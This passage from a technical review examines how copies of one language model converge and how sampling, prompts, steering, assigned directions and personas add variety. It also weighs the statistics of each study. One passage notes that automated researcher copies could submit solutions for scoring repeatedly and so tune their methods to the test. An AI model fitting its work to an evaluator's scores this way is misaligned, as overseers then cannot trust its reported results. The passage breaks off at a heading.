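He and colleagues counted a choice as copied if it fell within three cells of a neighbour's previous choice. By this measure, people copied 54 per cent of the time, instances with the default prompt 77 per cent and instances with a random start 86 per cent. The average distance between two people's choices in a group fell from 43 cells in the first round to 10 in the last. In all the artificial groups, it ended at two or three cells. Once all members of a group are drilling in the same small area, a neighbour's report adds little, which probably explains why the network no longer made a difference by the last round.

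The instances lost far more variety than people, whose inexact copying preserved some. Short paths still did not harm the instances, which is evidence against the idea that faithful copiers always do better when information travels slowly. This result does not show what happens when a designer adds links, because every player in all eight networks had exactly three links.

The copying rate may also exaggerate how much the instances influenced one another. It counts two instances as copying when they choose the same cell, even if they did so because their records were similar and neither followed the other. The instances also seem to have followed positions more than payoffs. The correlation between copying and earnings was 0.69 among people and at least 0.87 among the Bayesian agents, but 0.42 among instances with a random start and 0.25 among those with the default prompt.

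These results all come from one model, at one reasoning-effort setting, with one prompt template. Instances of another model might spread out without being asked. He and colleagues could not tell whether the instances failed to consider where the others would start or favoured midpoints, and the two cases could need different remedies.

### How much convergence happens without contact

The oil-drilling experiment had no group of unlinked instances, so it cannot show how much of the convergence came from communication. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) compared linked and unlinked instances in discussions of abortion, climate policy, immigration and elections. In each run, 25 instances of one small open-weight model played people such as a nurse, an accountant or a factory worker. Twelve received an opinion on one side of the question, twelve received an opinion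 on the other, and one began neutral. Over ten rounds, each instance wrote two or three sentences after reading its own last statement and its neighbours'. In a matching solo run, the same 25 instances read only their own statements. Both runs started from the same first-round texts, and a different model scored every statement from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for).

The variance of these scores fell from an average of 0.573 to 0.324 in the solo runs and to 0.113 in the groups. Slightly more than half of the groups' drop therefore occurred even without contact between instances. Nearly all the solo drop came between the first and second rounds. The instructions may have caused some of it, because only the first prompt told the instances to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion.

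Contact still reduced variety in 98 of 108 comparisons between a group and the same instances alone. In 53 runs, every instance that still held an opinion ended on the same side, and in 21 of those, all 25 were at the same extreme. If each member had averaged the opinions it read, the groups would have ended near the middle. The questions have no agreed right answer, so the instances were not persuaded by evidence. Hemmatian and colleagues report that networks of language-model agents tend to converge on accurate answers because the models lean towards correct information. On questions like these, the same kind of leaning may move a balanced group to one side.

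Who was in contact with whom mattered much less. Fadel and colleagues compared three networks:

| Network | Links per instance | Average loss of variance |
|---|---|---|
| None (solo) | 0 | 44% |
| Ring with a few shortcuts | 6 | 70% |
| Two loosely connected blocks | 6.4–7.1 | 82% |
| Everyone linked | 24 | 86% |

Only the difference between the ring and the fully connected network was statistically significant, and it was not significant when Fadel and colleagues used the opinions that the instances themselves declared. These two networks differ in number of links as well as shape. The two blocks had almost as few links as the ring but lost nearly as much variety as the fully connected network, so the number of links alone does not explain the results. The models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may keep to an assigned opinion better.

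An older experiment allows a similar separation on questions with right answers. In *Problem-Solving in Language Model Networks*, Regan, Gournail and Oka (2024) gave 25 instances of GPT-3.5-Turbo 100 high-school mathematics questions and let them revise their answers over four rounds. A majority vote was right about 50 per cent of the time after the first round. By the end it was right 63.9 per cent of the time when each instance reread only its own answer, 67.7 per cent when each read every other instance's answer, and 68.2 per cent in randomly linked networks with far fewer connections. About 14 of the 18 points gained therefore came from instances reconsidering their own answers, and only about 4 from reading the answers of others.

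The random networks matched the accuracy of full connection while using 28,600 input tokens per round instead of 125,000. This agrees with the view of Hemmatian and colleagues that moderately sparse networks suit groups of language-model agents, though the advantage here was lower token use, not higher accuracy. A third kind of network, in which a few hubs had most of the links, reached only 64.8 per cent.

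Regan and colleagues then fixed the answers of the two best-connected instances in the hub networks and left those two out of the vote. Accuracy rose to 88.1 per cent when both hubs always defended the right answer, and fell to 43.8 per cent when both defended a wrong one. Fixing the answers of two instances at the edge changed accuracy by less than one point. A parent in a decomposition tree is a hub of this kind, so if it passes its own tentative answer down to its children, it risks getting that answer back from all of them.

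### Changing connections and separate populations

Among people, partially connected groups can develop more complex innovations than fully connected ones. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with six identical model instances playing Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine items to make new ones, such as fire and water to make steam. The full game has 720 items. The instances had the same weights, rules and starting items. They could diverge only because random sampling led them to try different combinations, which gave them different inventories and histories.

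In one arrangement, all six saw everything the others made. In the other, they worked in three pairs, and members occasionally visited another pair for a while. The groups with changing connections made more discoveries. As in the potion simulation, separate pairs can follow different paths and later combine their results. If one pair makes scissors and another makes sheep, a visit can let them combine the two to make wool.

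This human effect therefore reappeared among copies that began identical, but only when Nisioti and colleagues assumed that the instances copied their neighbours' discoveries perfectly. In actual play, an instance often took some time to make an item it had seen a neighbour make. A single instance also explored no better than a program that combined items at random. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and a current model might copy reliably enough to make the assumption unnecessary. It might also have learned the game's logic so well that all six instances would try the same combinations.

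Software that uses language models to evolve programs often uses a similar idea. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes the method as storing a population of programs, prompting a model to edit one or combine several, and then running and scoring the result. Many systems divide the population into *islands* that evolve separately, with occasional migration between them. The variety is in the stored programs, so successive calls to a single model can develop different lines of work by starting from programs on different islands.

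Tests of islands suggest that some separation helps, though few isolate its effect. The cleanest comparison is in *FunFuzz* (2026), a system that writes test programs to exercise as much of a compiler's code as possible. Each configuration ran for 24 hours, so extra islands mostly divided the same amount of work into more parts. One island did well, five did best, and a larger number did worse because each island then had too few rounds of improvement. In the simulations, too, preserving variety took time away from refining good solutions.

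In *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026), merging all the islands into one pool hurt results more than any of the nine other changes tested. But the merger also removed the exchange of programs between islands, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of separation. *AdaEvolve* (2026) compared two fixed islands with five on two tasks. Two islands did better at circle packing (2.619 against 2.589) and five did better at signal processing (0.609 against 0.551), although the difference in signal processing is smaller than its stated uncertainty.

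There is little evidence that complete isolation helps. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) varied the probability that the system combined programs from different islands, and results improved steadily as it rose from 0 to 0.5, the highest value tested. Separate lines of work seem most useful when something brings them together, as with the people who solved the travelling salesperson problem in intermittent contact.

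### Writing alone before talking

Human groups often avoid early convergence by having members write down their ideas before any discussion, a procedure called the *nominal group technique*. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this and several other arrangements on writing research proposals in artificial intelligence. In most of the experiments, three instances of DeepSeek-V3 discussed a topic for several rounds and then produced one proposal. For each arrangement, the researchers ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics.

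The main measure was the Vendi score, which estimates how many proposals in a set are effectively distinct. For *n* proposals, a program measures the similarity in meaning of every pair, arranges the results in a matrix, divides it by *n* and finds its eigenvalues λ. The score is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The score for a set of fifty proposals ranges from 1, if all are identical, to 50, if they have nothing in common. It matched the majority judgement of five doctoral students in 87 per cent of comparisons.

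Each discussion yields a single proposal, so the score measures whether separate groups arrive at similar ideas. This matters to a designer who runs several groups and picks from the results. Variety within a discussion can follow a different pattern from variety between groups. Contributions within a discussion spread further apart over the rounds, even as the group settled on a general direction.

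Larger groups added little variety. The average score per topic rose by about 7 per cent, from 3.09 with three instances to 3.32 with seven. This comparison is more useful than the fall in score per instance, from 1.03 to 0.47, that Chen and colleagues stress. That fall comes mostly from dividing by a larger number. A group of seven still writes one proposal, so the score per instance would fall steeply even if size made no difference.

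Chen and colleagues conclude that dense communication speeds up convergence and that blind writing or subgroups can slow it. Some of the evidence from the discussions themselves fits. Contributions were most varied at the start when the instances wrote blind. When the system randomly split the instances into new subgroups each round, they continued to criticise one another's ideas in later rounds. The final proposals are another matter:

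| Instances | Ordinary discussion | Blind first round | Everyone sees everything, every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as senior researchers | – | 2.67 | 3.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as first-year doctoral students | – | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| GPT-5.1 as experts from different fields | 1.66 | 2.53 | 2.82 |

Full visibility produced more varied proposals than blind writing on all 20 topics for the senior researchers, but the difference for the doctoral students was within chance. With GPT-5.1, blind writing produced more varied proposals than ordinary discussion, so the arrangement of a discussion clearly matters, but not in the direction a simple warning against dense links would suggest. The arrangements also differed in who spoke in which round, so visibility was not the only thing that changed.

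One possible explanation is that blind writing stops members of a group from influencing each other but doesn't remove what they already have in common. People who write alone start with different knowledge, whereas model instances start with the same weights and nearly the same prompt. The openings of fifty separate discussions may therefore resemble one another, as the first choices in the oil-drilling game did. Longer discussions have more chances to diverge at random. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

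They also compared groups with different ranks. Across all topics, groups of first-year doctoral students had the highest score, 8.08, and groups of experts from different fields had the lowest, 4.65. An instance of DeepSeek-V3 acting as judge rated the experts' proposals slightly higher for quality, 8.50 against 7.88 out of ten. When all instances spoke as equals, those labelled senior produced slightly more variety within topics than those labelled junior (3.02 against 2.89), so a senior label does not narrow a discussion by itself.

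Transcripts suggest that a leader can narrow the discussion. In one discussion of neuroscience, the leader asked one member to cover brain imaging and the other to cover its limitations and ethics. The second member began by building on the first one's point, neither suggested another direction, and the final title combined themes already raised. Members began in this deferential way in about 61 per cent of the discussions with a leader, and openly disagreed in fewer than 1 per cent.

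The scores for variety are less clear. When Chen and colleagues measured variety within topics, groups with a leader scored lower than groups without roles (2.29 against 3.09), but they scored higher when all the topics were pooled (6.93 against 5.57). Another comparison in the same paper implies that the groups without roles scored only 1.66 within topics, which would reverse the first result. The human tendency to defer to a leader therefore appears in how the instances talk, but its effect on the variety of their proposals remains uncertain.

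### Ability and position

*Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of groups. The 108 groups had three, five or eight instances, drawn from eight models, and were tested on general knowledge, mathematics, chess moves, programming and writing. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, as human groups do. A single factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 43 per cent in research on people.

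The best predictor of a group's overall score was whether its more capable members had more links. In one set of five models, a star network with the strongest model at its centre scored 108, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The same five models scored between 87 and 97 with a weaker model at the centre, and 97 when they were all linked to each other. This matches a finding that human groups do better when their most able members do more of the work.

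The finding about putting stronger members at the centre cannot apply to copies of one model. If all members are equally capable, none is stronger, and the correlation between ability and links is undefined. The study also did not test how network structure affects identical instances, because all 32 of its single-model groups were fully connected.

In those 32 groups, going from three copies to five raised the overall score for seven of the eight models, and the average gain across all eight was about four points. A third round of discussion made almost no difference on average. The choice of model mattered far more than either change, since five copies of the strongest model scored about 120 and five copies of the weakest scored about 65. None of the mixed groups that Zhou and colleagues assembled scored as high as the five copies of the strongest model.

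## Adding variation by sampling and by changing the prompt

A designer who wants one strong model at every node can still try to make its copies differ. In the oil-drilling game, adding one sentence to the prompt moved the copies' first choices away from the centre of the map. Other methods change how the model samples words, what the prompt asks for, or what each copy reads. Any of these methods may make answers more varied without making more of them correct, so variety and correctness should be measured separately. Each method should also be compared with ordinary repeated sampling that uses the same amount of compute, because extra samples alone often produce a right answer.

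### Temperature

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token *i* a score *z*, and a setting called *temperature*, *T*, controls how these scores become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A higher temperature evens out the probabilities and a lower one sharpens them. The table shows two cases with three possible tokens each.

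| Probabilities at *T* = 1 | At *T* = 0.5 | At *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 91%, 7%, 2% | 52%, 28%, 20% |
| 99.8%, 0.1%, 0.1% | nearly 100%, 0%, 0% | 94%, 3%, 3% |

Doubling the temperature makes a large difference in the first case, but in the second the model still picks the favourite 94 times in 100. A designer can't raise the temperature much further, because the temperature affects every token in the answer. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and a higher temperature raises the chance that each token damages the answer from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The chance of an undamaged answer then falls from 82 to 13 per cent.

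Sampling can also change the wording of a response without changing the idea. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues) found that models kept giving similar responses to open-ended requests even at high temperatures. The paper attributes this partly to the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) tested temperatures from 0 to 1.2. Higher temperatures made it more likely that at least one of many programs worked, though the gain seemed to level off. Repeated attempts often changed small details of the code but kept the same mistaken idea.

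### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) change the prompt instead. In *Verbalized Sampling*, they ask one instance for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. The instance writes all five in one context, so it can see its earlier jokes and avoid repeating them, which separate copies cannot do.

They trace the lack of variety to the human ratings that developers use in post-training. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses, raters tended to prefer the one that a base model found more probable. If π₀(*y*) is the base model's probability of response *y* and *r*(*y*) is the response's real quality, training on such ratings leads to

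$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\gamma} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Here α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β is how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. When α is positive, γ is above 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If three equally good jokes have base probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, a γ of 5 changes these to 92, 7 and 1 per cent.

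Even a temperature that acted on whole responses could not simply reverse this. Setting it to γ would restore the base probabilities of equally good jokes, but it would also divide *r*(*y*)/β by γ, weakening the model's preference for good jokes over bad ones. Verbalized sampling is meant to avoid this trade-off by changing which response is typical. When the prompt requests a range of jokes instead of one, the typical reply is a varied set rather than a stock joke.

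In creative writing, the method raised a computer measure of variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under direct requests. Human raters also compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

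For jokes, nearly all of the gain comes from asking for a list, while for stories it comes from asking for probabilities. The computer measure used 30 responses per topic from every method, so extra samples do not explain the improvement. The basic version of the prompt somewhat lowered writing quality, as judged by another model, though the drop was smaller for larger models.

When a question has many right answers, such as "Name a US state", a model that varies its answers when asked repeatedly covers more of them. With verbalized sampling, nearly all the answers to such questions were still correct. However, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking for all the answers works about as well as verbalized sampling or better. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of the valid answers when asked for all of them and 78 per cent with the original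 verbalized-sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92 and 89 per cent.

These tests provide little evidence about hard problems with one right answer. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which two models wrote 1,000 mathematics questions and smaller models were trained on them. The smaller models' average accuracy fell from 32.8 per cent to 30.6 per cent after training on questions written one at a time, but rose to 34.3 per cent with questions from lists and 36.1 per cent with questions from verbalized sampling. More varied questions led to more correct answers here, but only through further training.

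### Plans before solutions

PlanSearch (Wang et al., 2024) varies the plan for a program before any copy writes code. The model first lists three to six observations about the problem. Software forms every set of at most two observations, including the empty set, so four observations give 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 sets. For each set, a separate call to the model derives further observations. After another round of combining, the model writes a plan from each set, criticises the plan to produce an alternative, and turns both into code. One problem usually yields 300 to 400 programs. Many of the observations may be false, but they give the copies different starting points.

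In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote five plans for each of 75 problems and 25 programs from each plan. For a given plan, the share of programs that worked tended to be close to either 0 or 100 per cent, so whether a program worked depended mostly on its plan. Suppose one plan in five is right, and that a right plan always leads to a working program and a wrong plan never does. Then the chance that 25 programs include a working one is 20 per cent if they all share one plan, and 1 − 0.8^25, or 99.6 per cent, if each has its own independent plan.

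On a benchmark of competitive programming problems, 200 attempts with PlanSearch solved more problems than 200 ordinary samples:

| Model | One ordinary attempt | 200 ordinary attempts | 200 PlanSearch attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4% | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.3% |

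However, a single PlanSearch attempt was often less likely to work than an ordinary one, because the method spreads attempts over more ideas, most of which are wrong. It helps only if there is a way to pick out the successful attempts. When Wang and colleagues discarded programs that failed a few public tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed only 20 submissions to reach 77.1 per cent.

PlanSearch uses more tokens than ordinary sampling for the same number of attempts. A PlanSearch program took an average of 1,428 generated tokens, compared with 244 for an ordinary sample, so 200 PlanSearch programs used as many tokens as about 1,170 ordinary samples. Ordinary sampling did better up to about 10,000 tokens per problem, which is enough for roughly seven PlanSearch programs or 41 ordinary samples, and PlanSearch did better above that.

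The method added almost nothing for o1-mini, the only model in the table that reasons at length before answering. Such a model may already consider several plans within one attempt, and current leading models also reason this way. However, *PRISM* (2026) reports that repeated samples from post-trained models still follow the same lines of reasoning. It proposes a control that brings out different correct approaches, and finds that this keeps the model's attempts at mathematics and programming problems varied during reinforcement learning.

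### Choosing varied first answers

In ordinary debate between copies, five instances might begin with the same answer and have nothing to discuss. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sample ten answers and start the debate with five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. If seven of the ten are A, two are B and one is C, the chosen five include all three. A random five might well leave out C.

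They tested this with five copies of each of two small models. The accuracy figures below are averages over six benchmarks.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer among five random first answers | 79.2% | 74.2% |
| Right answer among five varied first answers | 91.0% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy of a vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Accuracy after ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
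| Accuracy after debate from varied answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |

The right answer was present much more often, but accuracy was only about one point higher than with a simple vote. The selection may even hide useful information, because the seven-to-two-to-one split shows which answer the model gives most often and the chosen five may not.

The comparison also favours the varied debates because they begin with ten samples, while the vote uses five. If the ten samples contain at most five different answers, the selection keeps them all, so the chosen five include the right answer exactly when the ten did. Drawing ten ordinary samples would therefore include the right answer just as often, but selection fits the different answers into a smaller debate.

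Zhu and colleagues conclude from a mathematical argument that varied first answers make a debate more likely to succeed. They assume that the chance of success never falls as the number of different answers rises, which is close to what they set out to prove. In their data, variety in the first answers correlated with the gain from debate at only 0.07 for the Qwen model and 0.02 for the Llama model.

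Copies also need a way to recognise the right answer once one of them has given it. Zhu and colleagues trained the models to state their confidence and to take one another's confidence into account. If more confident answers are right more often, the expected chance of a right answer rises from round to round, unlike in the debate model of Choi and colleagues. With this training and random first answers, accuracy reached 75.5 per cent for Qwen and 70.9 per cent for Llama. With the same training and varied first answers, it was 76.0 and 70.8 per cent, so nearly all of the improvement came from the training.

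### Steering one model in several directions

A designer with access to a model's internal activity can vary that activity instead of the prompt. Kim and Torr (2025) do this in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* to counter slanted questions. If a model is asked, "Which health risks of the food additive MSG have scientists proven?", it may accept the assumption that they have proven some, and copies given the same question may all make the same mistake.

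MoLaCE compares the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts that differ in slant, such as requests for evidence supporting a claim and requests for evidence against it. The average difference gives a direction *v*. While the model answers, the method changes its activity *h* at a middle layer to

$$h + \alpha v$$

where α takes seven values from −3 to 3. This produces seven variants of one model. They share all their trained weights, but adding a fixed vector at a layer is equivalent to changing one set of the model's parameters. The difference between these variants is therefore more like a lasting difference than anything a prompt can create.

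In one test with a Llama model, at least one of the seven variants was right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for the unsteered model. No single value of α worked consistently well, and individual variants scored between 17 and 38 per cent. Seven samples from the unsteered model would also have included a right answer more often than one sample, so the doubling does not show how much steering adds beyond repeated sampling.

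Most of the potential gain is lost without a good way to combine the variants. Across three models and several kinds of slanted prompt, a majority vote scored between 11 and 54 per cent, and equal weighting scored between 13 and 39 per cent. MoLaCE, which gives more weight to the variants that suit the slant of the prompt, scored between 39 and 85 per cent. On neutral questions from a test of common misconceptions, it raised accuracy from 27 to 45 per cent for one model, from 64 to 74 for another and from 49 to 51 for a third. Ordinary debate between four copies raised the accuracy of the first model but lowered that of the other two.

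### Assigned starting directions

Copies that work for days have more time to converge, but also more time to benefit from starting differently. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model ended up no better than the weaker one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels. The copies posted their findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code, so they formed a peer network in which each copy could see all the others' work.

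One team of nine received no directions. In another, each copy received a different and deliberately vague one, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Wen and colleagues sorted the ideas into eleven families and measured how evenly the copies spread over them. If *p* is the share of copies working on each family, the measure is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The diversity measure is 0 when all nine copies work on one family and about 3.2 when each works on a different one. The team without directions soon concentrated on a few families, such as having the model learn from its own predictions, while the team with directions remained more varied.

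The team with directions also got better results, reaching a score of 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team without directions reached almost three times the human score, or a little under 0.7. Both teams had nine copies and the paper compares them by hours worked, so the gain did not come from running more copies.

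This is the clearest case in which giving copies of a strong model different starting points improved their final result. But it compared only one team of each kind, and the copies could submit solutions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test. The best method still scored 0.94 on a mathematics dataset and 0.47 on a programming dataset, neither of which the copies had worked on.

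The variety had to come from outside the model's usual preferences. In smaller trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, and progress was much worse. The ideas clustered around the same few approaches that the undirected team had favoured. Many were also ineffective, and copies committed to them lost time.

A later experiment found no benefit from assigned directions. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 the task of reducing faults such as deception in small models. Starting the copies from different ideas written by human researchers did not improve the results, and teams that explored a wider range of methods did no better. Anthropic reports that 98 per cent of the methods proposed for reducing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a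 user's mistaken beliefs, used one published technique. The copies still found better methods than the human researchers had proposed, although the humans had no chance to test and revise theirs.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. In the later one, all the copies began with a shared survey of existing methods. If the survey contained a good approach, refining that approach may have been more useful than looking elsewhere, as on a landscape with one main peak. The directions in the later experiment were also specific proposals that the copies had to try before moving on, whereas those in the earlier experiment were vague and left room to adapt. No experiment has yet varied these factors separately.

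Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tried forcing novelty by rejecting any proposal that another model judged too familiar. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, and the novel methods sometimes performed better. Such a filter doesn't require a list of directions, but it can favour an unusual idea over a good one.

### Dividing the evidence

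Directions and hints change how a model uses what it already knows, while separate documents can give each copy information that the others lack. Suppose that one of eight files reveals why a program crashed and that each copy can read two files. If four copies all read the same two randomly chosen files, they will find the cause only a quarter of the time, however often the designer samples their answers. If they divide the eight files among them, one copy will always read the file that reveals the cause, and the four copies will cost no more to run.

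A vote would lose this advantage, because three of the four copies have not seen the crucial file. The parent has to collect each copy's findings and evaluate them directly.

The task is harder if the explanation depends on facts in two different files. If the eight files are divided into random pairs, one copy gets both facts only one time in seven. Otherwise, two copies each get one fact, and either may reach a wrong conclusion, as people did when researchers divided information about job candidates among them. The parent can still combine the facts if the copies report them, but not if they report only their conclusions.

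## Adding variation by assigning roles, compared with mixing models

A designer can also give each copy a role, for example by telling one that it is an expert mathematician and another that it is a careful logician, then asking both the same question. Such a description, or *persona*, takes only a sentence or two and needs no extra documents. It could change which questions a copy gets wrong, so that copies with different roles could correct one another, or it could change only the vocabulary and emphasis of the answer. The alternative is to mix different models. This brings lasting differences, but the models usually differ in ability too, so some members of the group are weaker than the best one.

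### Personas and models side by side

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested both assigning roles and mixing models in one experiment. They ran three open-weight models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, medicine and common sense. Groups of two to sixteen members either voted once without debate or debated for four rounds before voting. The table gives the best accuracy each kind of group reached across the sizes tested.

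| Group | Vote | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| One model, different personas | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Three models, no personas | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Three models, different personas | 76.9% | 77.4% |

Personas alone added about half a point to the vote, while mixing models added six. But personas added more than five points when the models already differed, and the paper doesn't explain why the gain was so much larger. The comparison is uneven because the first two rows average three groups, one for each model, and the last two describe a single mixed group.

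The effect of personas also varied around the half-point average. On a set of formal logic questions, personas raised the score of a vote among sixteen copies by 5.6 points for the Qwen model and 11.9 for the Llama model, and lowered it by 0.8 for the Mistral model. Personas must have had almost no effect on the other six benchmarks, since the average gain was so small.

The largest gain from personas in the paper probably comes from better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning. In a further test on the same logic questions, groups of GPT-5-mini scored between 0 and 6 per cent in votes without personas and between 36 and 49 per cent with them. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. Groups that score far below that are probably giving answers in a form the scoring program can't read. GPT-4.1-mini, which did not have this problem, gained nine points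 in groups of two and four points in groups of sixteen.

### Counting effective channels

Yang and colleagues explain their results by the number of *effective channels* in a group, meaning independent sources of relevant information. Ten instances that reason in the same way would count as one channel. Yang and colleagues estimate this number without knowing the right answers, using the Vendi score of the group's full written responses, which they denote *K*\*. Chen and colleagues used the same score to count effectively distinct research proposals. For two responses with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues in the score's formula are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. A similarity of 0.9 gives 1.22 channels, 0.5 gives 1.75, and 0 gives 2.

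The theory behind the measure has a second ingredient. Suppose that each channel has a chance α of revealing any particular piece of evidence about the answer. If *H* is the uncertainty about the answer at the start, the expected uncertainty that remains after *K* channels is at most

$$(1-\alpha)^K H$$

With α at 0.3, one channel leaves up to 70 per cent of the uncertainty, two leave 49 per cent and three 34 per cent. The formula assumes that each channel provides evidence independently of the others. The estimate *K*\* can't be used to test this assumption, because it rises whenever responses differ in meaning, even if the difference is irrelevant to the answer.

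Results on ARC, a set of school science questions, separate the two. The last column repeats the estimate for correct responses only.

| Group | Accuracy of vote | Effective channels | Among correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 81.3% | 1.201 | 1.183 |
| One model, different personas | 81.5% | 1.349 | 1.318 |
| Three models, no personas | 83.8% | 1.245 | 1.223 |
| Three models, different personas | 87.5% | 1.521 | 1.484 |

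Personas raised the number of channels more than three times as much as mixing models did, but they raised accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 for mixing models. So on these questions, personas affected how the copies wrote much more than whether the group was right.

Yang and colleagues accept that not all variety is useful and argue that the useful kind is variety among correct responses. Across their experiments, it predicted accuracy better than overall variety did. Group size and type explained 6 per cent of the variation in accuracy, adding *K*\* raised this to 21 per cent, and adding the version for correct responses raised it to 39 per cent. But part of that link follows from how the measure is defined. The number of channels among correct responses can't exceed the number of correct responses, so a more accurate group has more room for variety among them. On ARC, personas also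 raised this measure more than mixing models did, but had almost no effect on accuracy.

### Whether roles change the errors

*Social Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a more direct test, which compares the mistakes of copies with the same persona to those of copies with different personas at a fixed temperature. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the error correlation was 0.690 when two instances had the same persona and 0.648 when their personas differed. For a Gemma model, the figures were 0.667 and 0.644. By the formula for correlated answers, the change for the Qwen model means that unlimited copies would be equivalent to 1.54 independent answerers instead of 1.45. The confidence intervals overlap for both models, so even this small improvement is uncertain.

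Results were more varied with a much stronger model, GPT-5.5 Chat. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three instances of it judge whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. A sceptic looked for contradictions and unsupported details, an advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and a domain expert checked names, quantities and coverage. All three judged the same evidence independently and could revise their verdicts after seeing one another's arguments. The table gives the correlation between their errors on six datasets with 1,950 examples in all.

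| Dataset | Sceptic and advocate | Sceptic and expert | Advocate and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE (claims from Wikipedia) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| RAGTruth (answers based on retrieved documents) | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| VitaminC (claims with subtle edits) | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| HaluEval (invented answers to questions) | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
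| Composed (four WiCE claims joined together) | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| All six pooled | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

The advocate and the expert tended to be wrong together on every set of claims. The sceptic's errors differed from the advocate's on WiCE and SciFact but were almost identical on the joined claims. Ji did not run a panel without roles, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the difference the roles caused.

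Instances assigned different roles can have weakly correlated errors even if none of them notices anything the others miss. Suppose a sceptic, an expert and an advocate all form the same estimate, between 0 and 1, of how well the evidence supports a claim. The sceptic accepts the claim if the estimate is above 0.7, the expert if it is above 0.5 and the advocate if it is above 0.3. When the estimate is between 0.3 and 0.7, the sceptic and the advocate disagree, so one is right and the other wrong, and their errors look fairly independent. But a majority accepts the claim exactly when the estimate is above 0.5, so the panel always makes the same decision as the expert would alone.

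Ji's attempt to improve the roles fits this account. Ji used an automatic procedure to rewrite the three prompts and compared seven new versions with the original on 120 examples. The best version raised accuracy from 53.3 to 59.2 per cent, but the gain is not reliable after correcting for the number of versions tried. It fixed seven examples, and the original panel had declined to give a verdict on all seven. The 49 examples it got wrong were also wrong under every other version, including the original. In 40 of those 49, the evidence supported the claim and the panel rejected it. Rewording the roles changed the panel's threshold for accepting a claim, but it didn't give the panel a way to judge the remaining cases.

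The rule for combining verdicts wasted some of the variety there was. It adopted any verdict that two instances shared, and applied the sceptic's veto only if no two agreed. On WiCE, the advocate and the expert nearly always erred together, so they could outvote a sceptic that was right. In human groups, too, an assigned devil's advocate tends to achieve less than a sincere dissenter.

### Personas that lower accuracy

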